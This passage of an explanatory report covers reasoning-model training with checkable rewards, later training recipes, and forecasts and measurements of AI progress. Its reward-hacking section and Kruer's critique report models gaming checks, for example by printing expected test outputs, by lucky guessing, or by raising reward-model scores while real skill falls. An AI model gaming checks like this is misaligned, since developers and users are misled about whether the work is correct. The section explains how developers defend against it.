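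Researchers have since looked for cheaper and more reliable labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes Math-Shepherd, a 2023 method that rates a step by how often continuations from it reach the right answer. LeanPRM itself takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a judge that reads proofs in ordinary language. However, *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that step-level reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in the GSM8K and MATH collections. The simple answer check remains common. The default method in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), for example, rewards only an exact match with the known answer.

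### What later recipes changed

Other groups found R1's results hard to reproduce. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University report that their first GRPO run scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, while DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same 32-billion-weight base model. They raised their score to 50% with five changes and published their code and data. Because they added the changes one after another, the gain from each may depend on the order.

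The largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came from replacing problems on which every attempt had succeeded or every attempt had failed. This keeps each batch full of useful comparisons. But *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this replacement steers training towards problems of medium difficulty, because the hardest ones seldom produce a success and so drop out. To correct this, it varies the number of attempts so that hard problems get more. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) instead increases the advantage of the rare successes, and reports better accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

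The ByteDance team also loosened clipping, raising the upper limit on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one from 1.2 to 1.28. Under the old limit (ε = 0.2), training stops pushing up a token with a probability of 0.01 once it reaches 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit. Unusual steps therefore gain little even when they work, and the model's attempts at a problem become nearly identical. DeepSeek had gone much further, using ε = 10 in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, and warned that a high value could make training unstable.

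The remaining changes dealt with length. The original GRPO averages over the tokens of each attempt, so a token in a failed attempt of 10,000 tokens counts a tenth as much as a token in one of 1,000. Training therefore does too little to discourage long, rambling failures. The team gave every token equal weight and added a penalty for excessive length, which starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to a full point at 20,480. A right answer, normally worth 1 point, is worth half a point at 18,432 tokens. The team had earlier marked unfinished attempts as wrong, which penalized sound reasoning for being long. Leaving those attempts out of training had by itself raised accuracy from 30% to 36%.

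R1 couldn't use tools such as search engines or calculators. In later recipes, models learn to use them while reasoning. The model writes a request, such as a search query, the software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) describes how its developers trained such a research agent. They first fine-tuned the model on recorded searches, training it only on the tokens it had to write itself, so that it wouldn't learn to make up search results. They then applied GRPO to whole research tasks, with one language model judging the answers and a second deciding doubtful cases.

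Training on long tasks is harder than training on exam questions because each attempt takes longer and gives less information about what went right. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long. As a result, R1 improved less on programming than on the AIME, where it doubled the score of DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model built on the same base. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems, R1 solved 49.2% of the tasks, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3. An agent may also take dozens of actions before it earns any reward, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the value of a single action often becomes clear only from the outcome.

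### Reward hacking

The training reinforces whatever earns the reward, even if it isn't what the developers wanted. A program could pass its tests by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected outputs, and GRPO would reinforce this like any other success. To make it harder for incorrect programs to pass, DeepSeek had a model generate test cases for more than 7,600 programming-contest problems and selected the cases that exposed known faulty solutions.

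A model can also earn a reward by guessing. R1's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, some with only four options. A model guessing at random on one of those would get two of eight attempts right on average. With two right, each lucky guess would get an advantage of +1.73, the same as a real solution would. The effect of lucky guesses mostly averages out, because the chains that lead to them have little in common. A consistent flaw in the check does more damage, because training reinforces the same trick every time it works.

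When DeepSeek trained a model using a reward model that scored how helpful its answers were, the scores kept rising while the trained model's performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. It had more success with a language model that compared short answers with a known correct one, but found this method less suitable for long or open-ended work.

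RLVR is therefore easiest to apply where a program can reliably check the result, which helps explain why the early gains were largest in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek left even mathematical proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning because it had no dependable way to check them. For tasks such as writing, it relied on examples prepared by people and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

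## Why some expected reasoning models to speed up progress

Optimists in early 2025 took DeepSeek's results as a sign that developers had found a new way to turn compute into performance and had barely begun to use it. They also argued that reasoning models could produce training material for their successors, and that the models had improved most at mathematics and programming, which AI researchers need. Easy early gains from the new method would produce a one-time jump, while models that help build better models could make progress compound.

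### Amodei's "crossover point"

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in late January 2025, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei explained why small training budgets mattered, though his main purpose was to argue for limits on chip sales to China. He distinguished three sources of progress. The first is larger training runs, which give smoothly better results. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. The second is better methods, which make each level cheaper, so an idea that doubles efficiency would cut the price of the 40% model to $5 million. He guessed that such improvements raised efficiency about fourfold a year. The third is that developers occasionally find a new kind of training to scale up, as they had in 2024 with reinforcement learning for chains of thought.

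Amodei wrote that developers were spending so little on this new stage that going from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He said they were now hurrying to spend hundreds of millions and then billions. He called this a "crossover point", at which a powerful method is still so early on its scaling curve that it can improve quickly.

*The promise of reasoning models*, the Epoch AI essay that discusses Toby Ord's two futures, cites an estimate of about $1 million for R1's reinforcement learning, while leading companies often spent tens of millions on pre-training a model. DeepSeek's own figure is lower, at $294,000. Suppose a developer spends $50 million on pre-training and $1 million on reinforcement learning. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total by less than a fifth, from $51 million to $60 million. The next tenfold increase brings it to $150 million, and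 the one after that to $1.05 billion. The early increases are cheap, but once reinforcement learning makes up most of the cost, spending on it can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

Amodei's argument therefore supports a one-time jump, spread over the months or years that companies need to raise their spending. He did expect AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, most likely in 2026 or 2027, but he based this on the whole trend in spending and efficiency. He also said that AI systems could eventually help make smarter ones, so that gains would compound, but he was explaining why a country's lead might last, and this point doesn't depend on the crossover point. He claimed large gains from reasoning training only on "objectively measurable" tasks, such as mathematics and coding contests, and on reasoning that resembles them.

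### Erdil's forecast for 2025

Ege Erdil made the most specific forecast in *AI progress is about to speed up*, an essay written for Epoch AI around the start of March 2025. He didn't accept that larger pre-training runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Almost every leading model since GPT-4, released in March 2023, had used a similar amount of training compute or less, so the lull was weak evidence of what a much larger run would do. Companies had reason to delay larger runs because improving methods would let the same compute achieve more later, and because a cluster of chips could cost ten times as much as the training run it was for.

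He expected the next models to use over ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, around 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and perhaps a hundred times as much compute for reasoning-focused reinforcement learning as before. He assumed that better methods double efficiency every five months. A tenfold increase in compute is about 3.3 doublings, which equals about 17 months of better methods. Adding the ten months left in the year gives 27 months' worth of progress in ten months, more than in the whole period since GPT-4.

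That would be 2.7 times the recent rate, but the 17-month gain would happen only once. Progress would return to its old pace unless companies made another tenfold increase every year. Erdil's calculation supports a jump, and he did not expect AI to take over all work soon. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts, records that he gave only about a 30% chance to the full automation of remote work within ten years.

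Erdil's best evidence was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, the first released model trained with well over 10²⁶ FLOP of compute. It was far better than Grok 2, which used a tenth to a fifteenth as much. But it was only somewhat better than rivals trained with much less compute, which Erdil attributed to xAI's less efficient methods. He conceded that some of the improvement over Grok 2 probably came from xAI catching up on methods, so the comparison overstates the effect of compute alone.

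### How the forecast turned out

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the year-end results for two benchmarks that Erdil had forecast, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* gives OpenAI's revenue, drawing on audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron made public in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026).

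| | Before the forecast | Erdil's median for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best score | 71.7% | 90% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath, best score | 24% | 75% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI's revenue for the year | $3.7 billion | $12 billion | $13.1 billion |

Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose half as much as Erdil had predicted, and scores on FrontierMath rose a third as much. In a survey of 421 people about the same benchmarks, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, nearly as high as Erdil's. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, which was almost exactly right.

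The FrontierMath forecast missed by a wide margin. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled more than 100 runs of various models, counting a problem as solved if any run had solved it. Even this combined score seemed likely to level off below 70%. Models passed Erdil's mark in 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the three easier of the benchmark's four tiers, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch AI had corrected the test by then, and the corrections raised scores across the board, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The 2025 result therefore probably understates what models could do at the time.

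Erdil also expected AI to become superhuman at competitive programming during 2025, possibly by a wide margin. The results that year were mixed. An OpenAI system came second in the AtCoder Heuristics finals and would have placed sixth among 330 people at the International Olympiad in Informatics, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). In September, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems of the world finals for university teams, while the best human team solved 11, according to an OpenAI statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. In 2026, an OpenAI system won the AtCoder algorithm finals by a wide margin, with 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300.

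His predictions about agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating software, are harder to score. He thought that by the end of the year agents would reliably book a restaurant table or compile a list of small companies from financial filings, but would still be unable to finish most video games or do nontrivial video editing. The nearest benchmark is OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document. The best score on it rose from 24.5% to 72.6%. That is compatible with his expectation of enormous progress from a very low starting point, but OSWorld doesn't test the tasks he named.

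Revenue slightly exceeded Erdil's forecast. OpenAI was taking in nearly $2 billion a month by the end of the year, so its last quarter probably also beat the $4.5 billion he had predicted. He had expected the growth to come mainly from better agents and better handling of long documents and projects, not from complex reasoning. If he was right, the revenue is weak evidence of how much reasoning training contributed.

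### Checked solutions as training data

Companies can also train the next model on a reasoning model's checked solutions, as DeepSeek did when it built R1. The next model can improve on the first because the check adds information about which answers are right. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of solving each of 10,000 problems. If it makes ten attempts at each, it will solve about 8,900 of them at least once, which gives the developer worked solutions to problems that the model usually gets wrong. A successor trained on these solutions may solve many of the problems on the first attempt. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the yield would be lower. The problems that the model never solves add nothing, and some right answers come from faulty reasoning.

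Reasoning models' solutions can also improve models that answer without a chain of thought. Epoch AI notes that the non-reasoning version of Grok 3 did well on the 2025 AIME and infers that xAI trained it on the output of reasoning models. If so, part of the benefit of run-time compute passes into the next model's weights, so customers don't have to pay for it again with every question.

A feedback loop of this kind can work once without compounding. DeepSeek's one round raised the AIME score by about 4 points. If every round added 4 points, the score would rise steadily, at a rate that depended on how quickly developers could repeat rounds. If every round added half as much as the one before, all the rounds together would never add more than 8 points. For progress to compound, later rounds would have to add more or take less time, and developers would need a continuing supply of harder problems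 with answers they can check.

According to the Epoch AI essay, companies would probably invest heavily in producing such solutions, but would not devote most of their compute to it. Developers already had several ways to trade training compute for run-time compute, and earlier analysis suggested that they should spend roughly equal amounts on the two. Reasoning models gave them a reason to spend more on both. The essay's guess, based on very little data, was that these two effects would roughly cancel out and leave the balance unchanged.

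### From mathematics and code to AI research

The most ambitious argument was that progress could compound. AI researchers write programs, run experiments on computers and often get a number that shows whether an idea worked. A model that is better at programming could therefore help build a successor that is better still. Reasoning models seemed to strengthen this argument because their training improved the skills used in AI research. Some optimists also expected models that check their own work to make fewer mistakes on long projects, so that they could work as agents with little supervision.

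The argument holds only if the models' skills carry over from problems with checkable answers to work without them, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. It also requires that a lack of those skills is what slows research. If programming takes up half of a project's time and a model makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 55% as long as before.

In an essay, Epoch AI doubted that the skills would carry over so soon. It expected the great successes to come on "pure reasoning tasks", where the pre-training data contains plenty of relevant material and a program or another language model can easily judge the result. These might include legal writing, financial modelling and theoretical science, as well as mathematics and standard programming problems. Epoch AI gave a 3-in-5 chance that by the end of 2027 an AI given any mathematical statement could prove or disprove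 it within 30 days more reliably than any human mathematician.

But the essay argued that most valuable work is different. In video editing, for example, software instructions are easy to find online, but the judgement of what looks right is hard to put into words, and feedback on single edits is slow and expensive. The essay put much of AI research in the same category because so many of its tasks depend on the results of experiments, and said reasoning models were unlikely to automate the whole process within a few years. Its argument supports a large jump on a limited set of tasks, but no lasting change in the overall rate of progress.

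Erdil expected uneven progress for a different reason. He argued that evolution had spent much longer refining animals' ability to plan and stay coherent over long periods than it had spent on abstract reasoning, so those abilities should be harder to reproduce in AI. He predicted that at the end of 2025 AI would still be unable to write a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) for a language as complex as Rust.

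Forecasts that relied on compounding predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress surges, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* calls the actual progress on the benchmark surprisingly slow and considers what would follow if overall progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) says unusually fast progress had seemed quite plausible, and treats its absence as a reason to expect the full automation of AI research later. Progress may still have sped up, since a score can rise faster than before and fall short of a bold forecast.

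AI progress in mathematics then ran well ahead of one forecaster's predictions, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a mid-year review of those predictions. It reports that several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and that AI agents had settled more than a dozen open research questions with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers confirmed. Progress in practical logistics and video was only roughly on track, which is the kind of unevenness the Epoch AI essay had described.

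Software shows a similar divide, though perhaps not where the optimists' critics put it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* separates software tasks that an AI can easily check for itself from tasks that developers can check during training but the AI can't easily check while it works. The performance gap between these groups seems much larger than the gap between the second group and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If so, training on tasks with checkable answers isn't enough to make a model good at them, and much of its success on very large programs comes from testing its work as it goes.

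## Why others expected the gain to be brief or narrow

Many doubters accepted that reasoning models were a real advance. Some expected the fast gains to end once spending on reinforcement learning caught up with the rest of a developer's budget, or once good training problems ran short. Others thought the gains would be limited to mathematics, programming and similar work. A few well-known scientists considered language models the wrong approach altogether.

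### Catch-up growth

In a May 2025 newsletter essay for Epoch AI, Josh You made the most detailed case for a coming slowdown. Like Amodei, he thought developers had so far spent little on reinforcement learning for reasoning. He asked how long they could keep increasing that spending so quickly.

OpenAI hadn't disclosed how much compute its reasoning training used, so he had to infer it from clues. When OpenAI presented o3, the successor to o1, it showed a chart of AIME scores against training compute. On the chart, o3 had ten times as much compute as o1, and OpenAI released the two models only four months apart. The presenters didn't explain what the compute axis measured, but he thought it was almost certainly reasoning training alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be unlikely if the axis counted all of its training.

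The chart gave a ratio but no absolute amount, so he turned to R1, whose scores were close to o1's. Ege Erdil had estimated that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 20% of the compute used to pre-train its base model. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of its base model's pre-training compute, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used under 10²⁰ FLOP. But Nvidia and Microsoft had first fine-tuned their models on chains of thought from R1 and o3-mini, so little can be inferred from these low figures about how much compute it takes to advance the frontier. The largest training runs of any kind already exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP.

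If reasoning compute grows tenfold every four months, the middle of the three-to-five-month range he considered, it grows by three factors of ten a year. Total training compute was growing about fourfold a year, or 0.6 factors of ten, so the gap shrinks by 2.4 factors of ten a year. The initial gap, between 6 × 10²³ and 10²⁶, is 2.2 factors of ten, so reasoning compute catches up after about 11 months, in the spring of 2026. The table shows the same calculation for other starting points.

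| Assumed level of reasoning training | FLOP | Gap to 10²⁶, in factors of ten | Time until the two meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 1 × 10²³ | 3.0 | 15 months |
| R1, on Erdil's estimate | 6 × 10²³ | 2.2 | 11 months |
| o3, if o1 used as much as R1 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 | 6 months |

A sixtyfold difference in the starting figure moves the date by only nine months, so the argument holds even without detailed knowledge of OpenAI's training. It also holds if R1's figure is corrected, since DeepSeek's own accounts imply less than a third of the cost that Erdil estimated, and scaling the compute down in proportion adds less than three months.

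In the 11-month case, reasoning compute grows about 600-fold before it catches up with total training compute, enough for nearly three more tenfold increases like the one from o1 to o3. After that, it can grow only as fast as total training compute, which slows it from three tenfold increases a year to 0.6. If each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points to a score, as OpenAI's charts suggested, progress from this source would be rapid for a year or so and then much slower, although the models would keep what they had gained.

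Josh You concluded only that progress in reasoning models "may" slow down. He knew of no rigorous research on how performance scales with reasoning training, and R1 might differ from o1 in size and efficiency. Developers might also need many parallel experiments to find suitable problems and rewards, and if the cost of those experiments persisted, reasoning training might not scale as far as expected. But better data and methods might have caused most of the progress so far, in which case progress could continue after compute growth slowed. He thought reasoning models would very likely improve beyond o3, partly because OpenAI's researchers were so confident and had seen what was coming next.

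He expected growth in reasoning compute to fall towards fourfold a year in 2026 and thought capability gains might slow with it. If gains continued at the old rate after compute growth slowed, compute was probably not the main cause of the early progress.

### A limited supply of problems

The calculation assumes that developers can put the extra compute to use. Reasoning training needs problems that are hard, varied and checkable, and Josh You warned that a shortage of them could stall it. Other sceptics gave this risk more weight, pointing out in 2025 that developers had nearly matched o3-mini on benchmarks by training on only 15,000 to 120,000 problems, and that all the smooth scaling curves covered a small range of compute. Nobody had shown that the curves would continue to the scale of pre-training. Reasoning training might therefore be a one-time improvement that developers had mostly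 gained already, rather than something they could keep scaling.

A fixed set of problems also becomes less useful as training continues, because under GRPO, DeepSeek's training method, a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts succeed. As the model improves, it reaches this point on more of the problems, and using ten times as much compute on them adds little. The remaining problems are often ones it almost never solves, and it learns little from those too.

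Developers can partly get around this by letting the model write longer chains. Going from 50,000 tokens to a million would use 20 times as much compute per attempt without requiring new problems, but reaching the 600-fold growth above would still take another factor of 30. Developers can also have models write new problems, if they have a reliable way to get the answers. The supply of problems may be less of a constraint in software, where any program with good tests can serve as one.

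If this doubt is right, returns from reinforcement learning will shrink even while a developer can still afford much more of it. By 2026, further progress would have to come mainly from larger or better base models. The doubt would be wrong if reinforcement learning on the scale of pre-training kept producing similar gains for each tenfold increase.

### How much a one-time gain would be worth

The research organisation METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled people if the model completes it half the time. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that this measure recently accelerated because reinforcement learning was rapidly catching up with pre-training in scale. On this account, reinforcement learning had almost caught up in xAI's Grok 4 and possibly in GPT-5, although newer servers would still make it somewhat more efficient.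 If the acceleration ended soon, it would amount to a one-time gain of less than a year over the long-term trend.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimates a larger gain. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months, but the post puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025. Over two years, horizons would grow more than a hundredfold at the faster pace, compared with about elevenfold at the slower one. Models would end up with horizons roughly ten times longer than on the old trend, which would have taken another two years to reach that level.

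The post's best guess is that progress will start to slow in 2026 and return fully to the seven-month pace in 2027. The reason is again catch-up, since reinforcement learning probably could not keep growing so fast for much more than another year. The post adds that the pace will also drop soon if Toby Ord is right that most of the recent gains came from longer thinking. One commenter thought the slowdown had already begun after o3, judging by the tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

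These growth rates diverge quickly enough to test. A five-hour horizon would grow to about 54 hours in a year if it doubled every 3.5 months, or to about 16 hours if it doubled every seven months. A gradual slowdown during 2026 would produce a horizon between the two.

Despite this forecast, the post says the current rate of progress suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities, could be about three years away. A jump worth two years of progress can matter a great deal if the underlying trend is already that fast. The post adds that progress could speed up further if better tools or more capable models made AI companies' own research much faster.

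### Work without a checkable answer

A third group of doubters focused on where the gains appear. Newport's *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* compares AI companies to a car industry that has stopped building faster cars and started tuning the ones it has. Newport argued that training after the base model is complete can steadily improve products but can't keep producing large leaps in ability. He quoted the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who didn't hear many companies saying that 2025's models were much more useful to them than 2024's, even though the newer models scored better on benchmarks.

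People who held this view had to account for much stronger models by September 2026, when OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) noted that the proof, from an unreleased model, still needed independent scrutiny. Kruer's *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* (2026) argues that even a success of this kind is the most favorable case possible for the method, because the theorem already specifies the task exactly, mathematicians have examined its wording for decades, and the developers of the proof checker Lean designed it to resist false proofs.

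Kruer concedes that the leading companies can teach a model almost any specific task with clearly defined levels of performance. But he claims that the skill extends only to very similar tasks, and that small changes lead to failure or reward hacking. He thinks experts need to specify exactly what counts as success. Few people know both a field and how to write specifications, and the specification often has to change as the work reveals new difficulties.

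His example is processor design, where he says a typical project has about three specification and validation engineers for each design engineer. If AI did all the design work and none of the rest, the project would still need three-quarters of its engineers. The ratio is anecdotal, and AI might take over some of the validation. But specification and validation are real work that scores on ready-made benchmarks don't measure, because someone has already written the problems and the tests.

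Kruer also says that models still need laborious oversight on the simplest tasks. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that he had to supervise GPT-5.6 for three hours while it moved his playlists from one music service to another. Anyone can check whether a song is on a playlist, so a lack of checkable results doesn't fully explain why models need this oversight.

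On this view, 2026 should bring large gains in mathematics and code and much smaller ones in work that is hard to specify. Kruer's evidence that models lack real autonomy is that software companies still employ and hire their weakest engineers, who would score far below the models on benchmarks. If companies stopped because models had replaced those engineers, that would be evidence against his view. This test is slow because employment also depends on the economy and on how quickly companies reorganise. A more direct test is whether models trained on checkable problems improve on unfamiliar tasks that can't be checked in the same way.

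### Language models as the wrong route

Marcus has a more basic objection than the limited supply of checkable tasks. He has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks are not enough by themselves, and he favours "neurosymbolic" systems, which combine them with explicit rules and symbols as in ordinary programming. In a statement reproduced by Daily Planet, he called Apple's 2025 puzzle study pivotal because, in his view, it showed that better reasoning hadn't solved the problem of distribution shift, the failure of models on material unlike their training data. That is a strong conclusion to draw from the study, because part of it relied on unsolvable puzzles and its other results may reflect errors that built up as the models carried out a known method.

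At the start of 2026, Marcus forecast in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027 and that work on neurosymbolic systems and other new approaches would increase. He also wrote that many people would agree that scaling had reached diminishing returns. By his own count, 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 were right, but he expected to do less well in 2026 because the field had become more open to new ideas.

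Marcus's clearest test is a wager with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks. Ordinary adults can do some of them, such as following the plot of a new film, knowing when to laugh, and learning a new video game within hours. Others require expert skill, such as writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert. The hardest include writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. If AI systems can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus pays $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage pays $20,000.

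At those odds, the bet was worth taking for Brundage only if he was about 91% sure of success, and for Marcus if he saw just a 9% chance of being right. The bet also tests whether gains are limited to work that a program can check. A program could score the video games and the tenth task, which is to turn published proofs into a form that software can verify, and it could test much of the code. An AI that completed all three would still need to complete five more tasks that depend mainly on human judgement. Marcus could easily win even if reasoning models had greatly accelerated progress, because the bar is so high.

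OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, tested his position. It scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that it looked like a genuine advance but that he expected it to perform best "in verifiable domains". As far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Three days later he thought Astra might succeed at one or two of them, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

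Marcus felt vindicated when Astra built symbolic models of the environments as it worked. In November he extended the claim to the whole industry. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports that he accused companies of surrounding their models with conventional programming since late 2023 while letting the public believe that progress comes from larger models. The article cites an estimate that 98.4% of the code in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is infrastructure around a simple loop that calls the model.

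Astra's two scores show that the surrounding software matters, but a count of lines can't show how much of the performance comes from the code rather than the model. His account also doesn't explain R1-Zero's large gains on the AIME, which came from reinforcement learning alone, without tools. And if a language model can learn to write and use symbolic descriptions, that is also evidence that language models can do more than their critics expected. The wager avoids this dispute because it covers AI systems of any design, so he would lose the $2,000 if a hybrid did eight of the tasks, even though that result would fit his theory.

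Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that language models learn from the wrong material. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his startup AMI. These are meant to learn how the physical world works and predict the effects of actions. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* gives the figures behind one of his arguments. A typical language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or some 60 terabytes of text, while a four-year-old has taken in around 100 terabytes through the eyes, at roughly 2 megabytes a second over about 16,000 waking hours.

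The comparison shows that a small child receives as much raw data as a leading model, but through sight, which text covers poorly. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, though, so bytes are a rough measure of how much there is to learn. Reasoning training also doesn't depend on finding more text, because the model generates its own attempts at problems. This adds data, but attempts at mathematics problems still give the model no experience of physical objects.

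LeCun repeated his forecast in Seoul in October 2026. According to IT之家's *“AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界* (2026), he said the next breakthrough will come from systems that understand the physical world. He pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while fully self-driving cars and robots that do new tasks without training still don't exist. He gave no deadline, but a language model that learned to drive or handle unfamiliar objects as quickly as a person would be strong evidence against his forecast. Further gains in mathematics and programming would not be, because he already accepts that language models do well in those areas.

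## Whether measured progress sped up after reasoning models appeared

Measured progress sped up around when reasoning models appeared. From late 2024, the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose about twice as fast as they had since GPT-4's release, and METR's time horizons also began doubling faster. Whether reasoning models caused this is less certain, because models without reasoning training had begun to improve faster several months before OpenAI released o1-preview.

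### How the two measures work

A single benchmark can't track progress for long. If it is hard enough to challenge the models of 2026, those of 2023 nearly all score close to zero, and if it suited the models of 2023, today's nearly all score close to 100%. The ECI therefore combines many benchmarks of different difficulty, linked by the models that have taken several of them. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

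score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A program finds the values that best fit all the known scores together. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an illustrative α of 0.1, a model at 130 would score 27%, a model at 140 would score 50% and a model at 150 would score 73%.

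The scale's starting point and the size of a point are arbitrary, and the index fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Many of the other scores are uncertain by several points. For example, o1-preview scores 135.8 in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, with a 90% interval from 132 to 139. Scores also shift slightly between editions of the data.

METR uses a similar curve but measures difficulty in hours. Its test suite, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contains over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human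 time at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish much sooner. A model with that horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

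### Testing for an acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most careful test of whether progress sped up. It looks for a speedup in the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, and two indexes the researchers built themselves. One index combines several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath and mock versions of the AIME. The other uses WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code.

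They compared eight ways of fitting a trend to each dataset. The simplest was one straight line. Another used two independent straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. A third used a single line that could bend at whatever date fit the data best. The other five were curves that steepen continuously, ranging from a slight upward curve to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

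A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so the researchers tested each trend on data that hadn't been used to fit it. For the ECI, they first fitted the trends to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far off the predictions were for later models. They then added the later models one at a time, refitting the trends and repeating the test after each. They had decided in advance to give most weight to predictions up to six months ahead.

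They also checked whether the result depended on how they selected models, and the broad conclusions were the same in all four versions they tried. One used only models that set a new record, and another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A third tracked the best score available each day, and a fourth filled in the days between records with a smooth line, so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

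On the ECI, the METR horizon and the mathematics index, the pair of lines predicted best overall. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep as the other. In the terms used for the forecasts of early 2025, this is a one-time jump followed by a steeper slope. However, several of the ever-steeper curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the study doesn't rule out compounding. The researchers also chose the candidates in 2026, knowing that reasoning models had appeared, as no forecaster in mid-2024 could have.

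WeirdML V2 was the exception, because a single straight line fitted it best. The benchmark limits attempts and bans external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has prepared models for different conditions. But the data include only about a year of models from before reasoning training, which makes a change of slope hard to detect. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the acceleration missed some kinds of work.

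### How large the change was

Epoch AI updated the ECI comparison with data from September 2026 and found that the frontier trend had risen by about 14.2 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with about 6.4 for non-reasoning models.

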